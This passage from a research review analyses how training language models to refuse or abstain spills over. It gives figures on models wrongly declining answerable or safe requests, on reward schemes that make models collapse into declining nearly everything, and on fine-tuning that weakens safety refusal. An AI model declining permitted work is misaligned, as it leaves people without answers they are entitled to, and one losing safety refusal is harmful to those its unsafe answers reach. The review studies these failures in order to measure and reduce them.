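|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat only | 55.2% | 69.1% | 37.7% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 1.3% (5) |
| + CoCoNot refusals | 99.2% | 86.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% | 77.7% | 31.8% (121) |
| + refusals and contrast examples | 99.2% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 80.4% | 18.2% (69) |
| + refusals, contrast examples and refusal token | 99.5% | 87.8% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% | 13.3% (50) |

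The counts are approximate because some percentages don't correspond to a whole number of requests. This may be because the judge could label a reply as neither an answer nor a refusal.

Training on the refusals worked in all five categories, but it also raised the number of contrast requests the model wrongly declined from 5 to about 121. The refusals made up only about 5% of the training mixture, so by the earlier training-loss calculation, a model that couldn't tell which requests to decline would decline about 5% of all requests. This model declined contrast requests six times as often, so it had learned to decline requests that resemble the ones in CoCoNot.

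Adding the contrast examples removed about 52 of the wrongful declines. The extra 1,000 examples barely changed the proportion of refusals in the mixture, so they must have worked because they resemble requests that should be declined. The rewrites that Xue and colleagues made from harmful requests helped for the same reason. But 69 wrongful declines remained, 64 more than with UltraChat alone. CoCoNot has only one contrast example for every ten refusals. Jain and colleagues used equal numbers of each in their experiment with news questions, and declining no longer spread to other questions, so a higher ratio might have helped here too.

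A developer could look for more contrast examples in FalseReject, but all of its prompts resemble unsafe requests, so they wouldn't directly teach a model to answer a question that only looks incomplete or unsupported. In the FalseReject paper, Zhang and colleagues say that the refusal-token method does not directly tackle false refusals. This is a fair description of the token, but the contrast examples in the refusal-token experiment did reduce false refusals.

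The contrast examples had a small cost. Jain and colleagues report an overall score called F1:

F1 = 2*W* ÷ (2*W* + *E* + *M*)

where *W* is the number of warranted declines, *E* the number of wrongful ones, and *M* the number of requests that the model should have declined but didn't. Because *W* and *M* add up to 1,000 and the table gives *E*, the published F1 scores imply a value for *W*. It was about 477 with UltraChat alone, 917 with the refusals, and 907 with the contrast examples as well. The model therefore lost about 10 warranted declines and avoided 52 wrongful ones. Incomplete requests suffered the largest drop, and the rate for unsafe requests didn't change.

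F1 overstates the performance of models that decline too much, because the test has far more requests to decline than to answer. A model that declined all 1,379 requests would score 2,000 ÷ 2,379, or 0.841. The model trained on refusals without contrast examples scored only slightly higher, at 0.900, although the model trained on UltraChat alone scored 0.644. Wrongful declines would matter much more in ordinary use, where most requests deserve an answer.

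None of these figures measures over-abstention on ordinary trivia. The average score on a group of general-knowledge and reasoning tests was between 61% and 62% for every version, but those tests are multiple-choice and, as usually scored, don't let a model decline to answer.

### How a refusal token works

A refusal token is a marker the developer adds to the model's vocabulary. During training, every reply that declines a request starts with this marker, and every other reply starts with a second marker, the respond token. The model learns to produce the right marker first and then write a reply that fits it.

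Before responding, the model calculates a probability for each marker, including the refusal token. It normally picks one at random according to these probabilities, so if the refusal token has a probability of 0.3, the model starts with it about three times in ten. The developer can instead change how often the model declines, without retraining it, by setting a threshold above which the model always uses the refusal token.

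The marker strongly influences the reply but doesn't fully determine it. In one run on the CoCoNot test, the model declined in 1,019 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token and in 46 of the 323 that began with the respond token. Many of the mismatches in the first group were replies to humanizing requests, where the model said it had no opinions and then gave an informative answer.

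Even without a threshold, training with the token reduced wrongful declines from 69 to about 50. With 379 requests, the sampling error on this difference is roughly 10, so the evidence from this model alone is not strong. When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, wrongful declines fell from about 72 to 43 in Llama 3.1 but rose from 46 to 55 in Mistral. When they trained Llama-3 without contrast examples, adding the token changed the number of wrongful declines from about 121 to 125. The token therefore seems to reduce wrongful declines less reliably than the contrast examples do.

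### One threshold or several

Jain and colleagues also trained a model with five refusal tokens, one for each CoCoNot category. To make it decline humanizing and indeterminate requests more often, since these tended to have the lowest refusal rates, they set a threshold of 0.1 for those two tokens. For comparison, they applied the same threshold to the model with a single refusal token. The table's figures for warranted declines are again derived from the F1 scores.

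| Model and setting | Warranted declines (of 1,000) | Wrongful declines (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Single token, no threshold | 931 | 50 |
| Single token, threshold 0.1 | 960 | 86 |
| Category tokens, no threshold | 917 | 44 |
| Category tokens, threshold 0.1 for two categories | 938 | 45 |

The single threshold added 29 warranted declines and 36 wrongful ones, while the category thresholds added 21 warranted declines and only one wrongful one. Jain and colleagues say the single threshold doubled wrongful declines. The resulting rate of wrongful declines, 22.8%, is about double the category-token model's 11.6%, but only 1.7 times the single-token model's own rate of 13.3%.

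A hypothetical example shows why the results differ. Suppose a contrast request slightly resembles an incomplete one, and the single-token model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.25. Without a threshold, the model declines this request a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, it declines every time, regardless of what raised the probability.

Suppose the category-token model gives a probability of 0.75 to the respond token, 0.15 to the refusal token for incomplete requests and 0.10 to the other four refusal tokens combined. The model first finds the most probable refusal token, which is the one for incomplete requests. That token has no threshold, and the low thresholds for humanizing and indeterminate requests apply only to their own tokens. The model therefore uses the most probable token overall, the respond token, and answers.

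This rule also explains part of the favorable result. Where no threshold applies, the model now always uses the most probable marker instead of choosing one at random. In the example, it would previously have declined the request a quarter of the time, and now it never does. The change may have removed some wrongful declines in the other three categories and hidden a few that the low thresholds added.

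The comparison was also uneven, because the single threshold covered all five reasons to decline, while the category thresholds covered only two. Lowering all five category thresholds to 0.1 might have caused just as many wrongful declines. Jain and colleagues also chose 0.1 using the test requests, so the gain could be smaller on new requests.

Jain and colleagues also added up the probabilities of the five category tokens and applied one threshold to the total. At 0.6, the F1 score was 0.946, the same as with the two category thresholds. A single threshold can therefore do equally well on F1 if it isn't set too low, which suggests that the level of the threshold matters more than the number of thresholds. Separate thresholds are still useful to a developer who wants the model to give fewer opinions, for example, without becoming more likely to refuse incomplete questions.

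### Safe prompts that sound harmful

The CoCoNot test comes from the same source as the training data, so Jain and colleagues also used XSTest. The model trained on CoCoNot without refusal tokens fully refused 43 of the 250 safe prompts and 178 of the 200 unsafe ones. With a single refusal token, it refused 41 safe prompts, and with category tokens it refused 30. We can't tell from these results how much CoCoNot raised over-refusal, because the paper gives no XSTest result for a model trained on UltraChat alone.

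The apparent improvement from category tokens is also doubtful. When Jain and colleagues examined the replies that accounted for the difference, they found that the model had used tokens from other categories and given reasons unrelated to safety. GPT-4, which judged the replies, had counted these as compliance. The model may therefore have declined about as many prompts as before but given different reasons.

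Some of those replies may have been correct, since some XSTest questions have no sensible answer. But if the model replied that it could not answer a reasonable question, it had replaced over-refusal with a misplaced abstention. This is a particular risk with a mixed training set, because the model learns several acceptable reasons for declining and can apply the wrong one. A test that counts only safety refusals would miss these abstentions.

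Preventing the single-token model from using its refusal token cut full refusals of safe prompts from 41 to 14, but it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 181 to 127. Most users would not want that trade-off, and it shows that the token alone doesn't separate warranted refusals from over-refusals.

### Which examples caused the wrongful declining

The main limitation of the CoCoNot experiment is that Jain and colleagues added all five categories of refusal at once. The 116 extra wrongful declines could come mostly from the safety examples, mostly from the other categories, or from a combination, and each explanation has different implications for spillover.

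Let *D*(*s*, *k*) be the share of contrast requests declined, where *s* is 1 if the training data includes the safety examples and *k* is 1 if it includes the other four categories. The experiment without contrast examples or tokens gives two values:

- *D*(0, 0) = 1.3%
- *D*(1, 1) = 31.8%

The missing values are *D*(1, 0), for safety examples alone, and *D*(0, 1), for the other categories alone. If both were around 15%, each kind of training would contribute about half of the damage, whereas if both were close to 2%, the damage would come from combining them. The published results are consistent with either case, and also with a single category causing almost all of the damage.

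Two more training runs would supply the missing values, but the contrast results would also need to be split by the category each request resembles. If training on safety examples alone made a model decline answerable questions that look incomplete, that would be spillover from safety refusal to abstention, whereas declining only safe questions that look harmful would be ordinary over-refusal. The paper reports a single figure for all 379 contrast requests, so readers can't distinguish the two.

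Lowering the thresholds for humanizing and indeterminate requests caused almost no extra wrongful declines, which is weak evidence that few contrast requests come close to being mistaken for either kind. If so, the safety, incomplete and unsupported categories cause most of the wrongful declines. However, the test may contain few contrast requests that resemble humanizing or indeterminate ones, and the change in how the model picks its marker could also have hidden some errors. Counting the category tokens on the category-token model's 44 wrongful declines would be a better check, because that model attaches a category to almost every refusal. The count would show only which category the model confused a request with, though, and the training examples that caused the confusion might belong to a different category.

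The experiment with news questions comes closer to isolating a cause because all its added refusals belonged to one subcategory. Nobody has published the same kind of test for CoCoNot's safety examples.

### Open training recipes that include CoCoNot

Some developers publish their full post-training data and methods, so we can see what happens when CoCoNot is a small part of a much larger mixture. The best documented example is *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a set of models built on Llama 3.1. Its fine-tuning data has 939,344 prompts, including 10,983 from CoCoNot and another 100,000 from two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

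To measure the effect of the safety data, Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without all three datasets:

| Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | Safety average | PopQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 29.3 | 46.8 | 62.1 |
| Without the three datasets | 74.7 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 62.0 |

The three datasets raised the safety score by more than 18 points and barely changed the knowledge scores. PopQA is the most relevant knowledge test because it asks for facts about obscure people and things, and the model has to write its own answer. If the safety data had made the model decline many questions it used to answer correctly, the PopQA score should have fallen by more than 0.2 points. The PopQA result is better evidence against over-abstention than the multiple-choice scores in the other experiments.

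This evidence is not conclusive, though. Each PopQA question came after 15 example questions with answers, which strongly encourage the model to answer too. A user who asks a single question doesn't provide such examples. The score also counts only correct answers, and about 70% of the questions didn't receive one, so the model could have started declining many of those without changing the score. A separate count of declined questions would show whether it did.

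The safety average is no more informative about over-refusal, because most of its six tests contain only harmful requests. Lambert and colleagues say that contrast prompts such as those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, but they give no figures for a model trained without them. Their XSTest score, which combines safe and unsafe prompts, was 90.4% after fine-tuning. That is about 43 errors in 450 prompts, so the model refused at most 43 of the 250 safe prompts (17%). Most of the errors were probably over-refusals, since the same model refused 98.4% of the harmful requests in another test, HarmBench.

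Lambert and colleagues then used preference training followed by reinforcement learning. These stages reduced the number of XSTest errors to about 30, while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5. The 8B model's PopQA score stayed at about 29, but the 70B model's fell from 48.6 to 46.3 during preference training. The prompts available for that stage again included CoCoNot, along with many others. The drop could come from declining to answer more often, lost knowledge or changes in answer style.

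Any protection these models have against over-refusal may come as much from the other datasets as from CoCoNot. WildJailbreak also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that an earlier Tülu model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused only 1.6% of benign prompts written to resemble attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. To measure CoCoNot's contribution, Lambert and colleagues would have had to remove it and keep the other two datasets. They would also have needed a version with CoCoNot's refusals but without its contrast examples.

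Later projects have reused the recipe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied it to the OLMo 2 models, whose 1-billion-parameter version scored 87.6 for safety and 12.9 on PopQA. The PopQA score can't show whether the model failed a question because it declined or because it didn't know the answer. That ambiguity is serious for such a small model. *Puro-2B* (2026) used a version of the Tülu 3 mixture in which CoCoNot and the two safety datasets together supplied 10% of the text the model learned to produce. That experiment compared two pre-trained starting points on identical fine-tuning data, so its results don't depend on what CoCoNot adds.

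## Experiments that reward abstention by reinforcement learning

Most of the training described so far gives the model a reply to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The usual reward for factual questions has two values, one for a correct answer and a lower one for anything else. A wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", and a guess might be correct, so the model learns to stop saying "I don't know". Several research groups have added a third value for abstaining.

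### When abstaining pays

Suppose a model gets +1 for a correct answer, *r* for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

Abstaining pays better when this is less than *r*, which means

*p* < (*r* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60%. If the model would get a question right 55% of the time, answering earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, so abstaining is better because it earns 0.2. At 70%, answering is better because it earns 0.40 on average.

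In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set *c* to 1 and tried three values of *r*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
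| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more as the threshold rose. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it further to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. This second result is about what the formula predicts, because the additional questions to decline are those the model would get right 50% to 75% of the time. A developer who sets a high threshold therefore accepts some over-abstention in return for fewer errors.

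### How a model settles on declining everything

The formula treats *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, as fixed, but this chance changes during training. A model that rarely answers correctly at the start may learn to abstain before it learns to answer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in search agents, which are models that query a search engine several times before answering. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several pages, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *c* = 0, the threshold is *r*. They trained some agents "from scratch", with no earlier practice at searching, and gave others a "cold start" by first fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples from a stronger model.

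| Training | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, *r* = 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| From scratch, *r* = 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| From scratch, *r* = 0.20 | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Cold start, *r* = 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Cold start, *r* = 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| From scratch, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% |
| Cold start, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% |
| Supervised only, 10–30% refusals | 50.5–52.5% | 10.7–13.1% |

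A reward of 0.05 for declining should make the agent decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Early in training, an agent could be below 5% on many questions, but the training method can also cause collapse at higher success rates.

Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question and compares their rewards. Each reply's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of a group's eight replies are wrong and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. In a group with no correct answer, a small reward for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a large one.

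If the agent is right 10% of the time, all seven attempts fail in 48% of groups. In the other groups, the decline's advantage is negative but small, usually about −0.25. The average over all groups is about +1.1, so training favors declining even though the agent's success rate is twice the threshold. Once every reply in a group declines, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that group. It also stops practicing searches, so its success rate never improves. A cold start helps because most groups then contain a correct answer, which lowers the advantage of declining.

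Including unanswerable questions when training from scratch caused a milder version of the problem. When these made up 30% of the questions, the rate of declining rose by 51.7 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 16.7 points and wrong answers by 35.0. The agent was somewhat selective in what it declined, but it lost a third of its correct answers.

A faulty grader can have the same effect as a weak model. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, the trained model declined 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. The rules may have marked many good answers as wrong because of their wording, so that the model received little or no reward for answering.

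### Collapse on questions the model can answer

Penalties on hard questions can also make a model decline easy ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to begin each reply with a marker for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers measure its exact probability of answering.

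The researchers tested the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions therefore caused the over-abstention on easy ones.

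Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it has little effect once a model has almost stopped answering. If *s* is the probability of answering, the effects of both the reward and this penalty are proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 and only about 0.001 when *s* is 0.001. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

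Collapse can also be mistaken for progress, because the training reward rises as the model declines more questions. Declining earns zero, while answering everything earned a negative average reward. Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers once the model is in use. This avoided collapse in both models. However, the researchers designed the question mixture to meet their theory's conditions, and they didn't test freely worded refusals.

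### Adjusting the reward to each question

Zhang and colleagues kept abstention as an option during training but replaced the fixed reward with one that depends on the question. They first estimated *p* for each training question by running an agent trained without abstention, and they raised any estimate below 5% to 5%. The basic reward for abstaining was 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1.

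For a question with *p* = 0.3, the agent can expect a reward of 0.3 from answering. Declining gives 0.7 at γ = 1, so the agent does better to decline. At γ = 0.2, declining gives only about 0.21, so the agent does better to answer. The two choices have equal expected reward at *p* = 0.5 when γ = 1 and at about *p* = 0.25 when γ = 0.2.

A second adjustment prevents collapse. In each batch, the method compares the share of replies that decline with the share expected from the estimates of *p*. If the agent declines too much, the reward for declining falls, reaching −1 if the agent declines everything. A wrong answer still earns 0, which is then more than the reward for declining. If the agent declines too little, the reward for declining rises.

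With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch declined 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. In the cold-start agent, declining rose from 1.2% to 19.2%, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong answers fell by 15.7 points. The best fixed reward for comparison, 0.20, led to slightly more declining but about four points fewer correct answers. But at γ = 1, the agent trained from scratch answered only 32.2% correctly, and it was right less often on the questions it answered than an agent with no reward for declining.

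*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gauges the model's confidence from its sampled replies during training and adjusts the credit for abstaining accordingly. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but the method beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

### Abstain-R1

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to recognise questions that cannot be answered as asked, such as a maths problem with an undefined variable. Supervised training on 4,600 examples was followed by reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

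The model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. It could also receive 1 for using the required format.

The penalty of 1 for declining answerable problems changes when declining pays. Suppose a model solves 60% of answerable problems and always explains correctly what an unanswerable one lacks. If *u* is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *b* is the penalty, declining pays when

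*u* − *b*(1 − *u*) > 0.6(1 − *u*), or *u* > (0.6 + *b*) ÷ (1.6 + *b*).

Liang and colleagues tried three penalties and tested each model on a mixture of subjects:

| Penalty | Declining pays if *u* exceeds | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 38% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
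| 1 | 62% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

The final model, with a penalty of 1, declined 20.4% of answerable questions, 1.6 points more than the original model. But the original was a poor starting point because it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. A version trained without unanswerable questions declined 0.5% of the answerable ones and got 67.5% right, about 10 points more than the final model, but it declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

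This reward encourages a model to guess on clearly answerable problems, however little it knows, because declining loses a point and a wrong answer loses nothing. It therefore does not teach the model to admit ignorance. Some of the 20.4% may also be questions the model would have answered incorrectly, so the figure does not strictly measure over-abstention.

### Abstention tied to an instruction

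A model can also learn to abstain only when told that it may. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave short answers a reward of 1 if correct, 0.1 for declining and 0 if wrong, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The two models trained this way did not collapse, probably because both could already answer about a third of TriviaQA questions. One of them, MiMo-7B, became more cautious first, with wrong answers on TriviaQA falling sharply within 40 steps and correct answers rising mainly after that.

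The researchers then trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. This is surprising, since half the training prompts had also lacked it.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the replies a model produces. If the model never declined without the instruction, it was never rewarded for doing so, and training with the instruction didn't carry over to prompts without it. Sampling replies to both kinds of prompt early in training would test this. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt.

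Models can learn to abstain even when the prompt doesn't invite them to. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to reject causal claims that the evidence didn't support. The test prompts told the model to act on a flawed analysis and didn't ask whether it was sound. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of the 40 replies rated, although these came from only eight question templates. Supervised training alone also reached 100%, so the experiment can't show what the reward added, and it doesn't contradict the result from Wang and colleagues, which concerns reinforcement learning.

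### Whether spillover into safety has been measured

None of these studies reports how often a model declines safe but harmful-sounding requests before and after reward training, so they do not show whether rewarding abstention raises over-refusal. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Yin ran such a test, and Liang and colleagues describe safety risks as outside their scope. The main results of the other studies cover factual questions, maths and unanswerable questions.

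Yin tested for excessive refusal within the same kind of task. On 281 well-supported claims, the original model wrongly refused 8.9% and the trained model 1.1%, according to an automatic judge. A control model, whose supervised training paired the prompts with shuffled answers, refused 91.1%. The well-supported claims serve as contrast examples for judging evidence, but only five were explicitly held out from training, and they don't test sensitivity to alarming words.

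*TruthRL* provides the best evidence on whether abstention spreads to a different task. After reinforcement learning on CRAG, the model declined 2.7% of GSM8K maths problems, up from 0.7%, and its correct answers rose slightly to 84.6%. A supervised version, trained to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts, declined 91.3% of the maths problems. Abstention spread much less with reinforcement learning in this comparison, though the supervised version may also have stopped working through problems step by step.

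A good result on maths doesn't rule out over-refusal, since the model that Xue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning refused no maths problems but still over-refused heavily. The *TruthRL* models would need to be tested for over-refusal on a benchmark such as XSTest, both with and without the instruction to say "I don't know" from their training, because their abstention may depend on that instruction.

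## Low-rank training and other limits on what training may change

In full-parameter training, every weight in a model can change, including weights that affect requests unlike any in the training data. Developers can restrict these changes, most often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Bianchi and colleagues used for their safety tuning. If spillover happens because training changes more of the model than the new behaviour requires, LoRA should reduce it even with the same training examples.

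### How LoRA limits an update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices that transform the internal signal at each layer. LoRA leaves such a matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where *r* is the rank. Training changes only *B* and *A*. In practice, developers also multiply *BA* by a constant that sets its strength.

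A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix. At rank 1, they have a total of 8,192, or 0.05%.

An update with few weights can still have a large effect. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so for an input *x* the update adds (*a*·*x*)*b* to the matrix's output, which is the fixed direction *b* scaled by *a*·*x*. Suppose that adding *b* makes a refusal more likely. LoRA can then produce a model that refuses selectively, if *a*·*x* is large for harmful requests and close to zero for all others, or one that refuses almost everything, if *a*·*x* is large for almost every request.

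The hypothesis is that LoRA changes other behaviour less than full-parameter training does when both teach a model to decline target requests equally often. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same examples, one with each method, and compare them when both decline the same share of new target requests. Otherwise, LoRA could appear to change other behaviour less only because it had taught the model less. If the hypothesis is right, the LoRA copy should decline fewer safe requests after knowledge-abstention training, and after safety refusal training it should decline fewer trivia questions that it could have answered. If it declined as many as the other copy or more, across several ranks and learning rates, the hypothesis would be wrong.

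### Safety tuning of reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, ran part of this test on models that reason at length before they answer. Safety tuning often makes such models worse at reasoning. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. They made five passes through the data with full-parameter training and ten with LoRA, usually at rank 1, and tested the models after each pass.

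LoRA made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did, and kept their maths, science and coding scores much closer to those of the original models. It probably did not preserve reasoning only by teaching less refusal, because the models were compared at many points in training. Rank 1 did as well as higher ranks, or nearly as well. In the 14B model, full-parameter training changed most layers in many more directions (an effective rank of about 40 to 100), so much of that change was probably unnecessary for learning to refuse.

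However, the safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they couldn't detect over-refusal. Good maths and coding scores don't rule it out either, as the model that Xue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning showed. The success of rank-1 training could even be a reason to suspect over-refusal, because a single direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests might also make it refuse safe ones that resemble them.

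Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA was "no longer effective" when they safety-tuned an instruction-tuned model and tried to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing ability is roughly proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) ÷ number of independent dimensions the ability uses.

On this account, an unnecessarily high rank does little harm to reasoning because reasoning uses many dimensions, more than instruction following does. The limit matters for spillover because Son and colleagues found their effects in instruction-tuned models.

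### More correct answers, fewer safety refusals

Factual and safety behaviour may depend on some of the same parts of a model, which would make it hard to change one without changing the other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested this on Llama-3-8B with several edits meant to raise its score on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA consists of questions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person, that people often get wrong because of a common misconception.

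The edits raised TruthfulQA scores but also weakened safety refusal. In one series, the strongest edit nearly doubled the score, and the model then gave unsafe answers to about three-quarters of AdvBench requests. Mild edits changed the score and safety refusal much less. The researchers traced the link to some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, that contributed both to false answers and to safety refusals.

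Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness in this experiment as giving correct answers rather than abstaining, and their definition includes not withholding harmless information needlessly. Their result therefore doesn't show that teaching a model to say "I don't know" weakens safety refusal. Their edit encourages the model to answer, whereas knowledge tuning teaches it to decline, so the two could have opposite side effects. Llama did decline more AdvBench requests after Son and colleagues' knowledge tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues' edited models might also have over-refused less, but they weren't tested on safe requests that sound harmful.

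### Keeping safety refusal through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice commonsense questions and then tested it on AdvBench and StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. They compared "vanilla" fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8, and their own method, which keeps updates orthogonal to refusal features. The vanilla fine-tuning presumably updated all parameters, since the paper lists it separately from LoRA.

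| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject | Correct on training task | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 67.2% |
| Full-parameter | 9.2% | 9.9% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 1.0% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| Orthogonal updates | 0.6% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

The AdvBench percentages correspond to 4 unsafe answers out of 520 before training, 48 after full-parameter training, 15 after LoRA and 3 after orthogonal updates. LoRA preserved much more of the model's safety refusal than full-parameter training did, and orthogonal updates preserved practically all of it.

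The 68.7% in the last column is the average of the seven scores for full-parameter training, which the paper incorrectly gives as 56.15%. The paper therefore claims that orthogonal updates improved the average by about 19 points, but the gain was only 6.4 points. Plain LoRA had a slightly higher average than orthogonal updates. The results for Qwen2.5-7B contain a similar error, with a printed average of 61.3% for a row that averages 70.0%.

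The full-parameter run may also have been a weak comparison. It reached only 59.2% on the task it trained on, over 20 points less than LoRA, although full-parameter training can normally fit a task at least as well. The appendix lists a single learning rate, 0.0002, alongside the LoRA settings. That rate is common for LoRA but high for full-parameter training, where it could damage a model. If both runs used it, some of the 9.2% may be due to the learning rate rather than the number of weights trained.

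LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared in Qwen. Unsafe answers on AdvBench were 0.2% after full-parameter training and 0.6% after LoRA, and on StrongReject they were 3.5% and 3.2%. LoRA also preserved factual accuracy less well. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question, Qwen scored 47.3% before training, 47.5% after full-parameter training and 43.8% after LoRA. Llama's score fell by 0.2 points after full-parameter training and by 1.6 after LoRA. These results count against the claim that low-rank updates always disturb a model's existing behavior less than full-parameter training does.

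The training data also matter. When Mahmoud and colleagues made harmful examples about a tenth of the training set, LoRA still preserved more refusal than full-parameter training in both models. But the LoRA-trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 55% of AdvBench requests, so low rank did little to protect refusal when the model was trained on examples of the opposite behaviour.

### Updates kept orthogonal to refusal features

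LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but training still determines which ones. The orthogonal method rules out specific directions. Mahmoud and colleagues first found features linked to safety refusal using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They discarded any of these refusal features also linked to wrong answers. The remaining features define a refusal subspace *S*, which contains every combination of their directions.

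At each training step, the gradient *g* gives the change that the training examples call for. The method subtracts the part of *g* that lies in *S*:

*g*⊥ = *g* − Π(*g*)

Here Π(*g*) is the projection of *g* onto *S*, the point in *S* closest to *g*. In two dimensions, if *S* is the horizontal axis and *g* is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the model receives the update (0, 4). It can still learn the task through the vertical part, while its refusal features should stay roughly the same.

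A control experiment shows that restricting an update is not enough to protect refusal if the restriction ignores where refusal is represented. When the researchers protected 100 random features in each layer instead of refusal features, Llama gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of AdvBench requests, about the same as with plain LoRA. On StrongReject, Qwen gave 7.0% unsafe answers with random features protected and 1.6% with refusal features protected.

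Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a softer version of the same idea. Their method trains small modules that edit the model's internal activity and leaves the original weights fixed. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit inside the refusal subspace)²

A larger λ protects refusal more strongly. In the main test, which deliberately included harmful training examples, the two main models still refused at least 97% of harmful requests with this protection, compared with less than a third with ordinary LoRA. However, the protected models scored 6 to 10 points lower than the LoRA models on tests of general ability.

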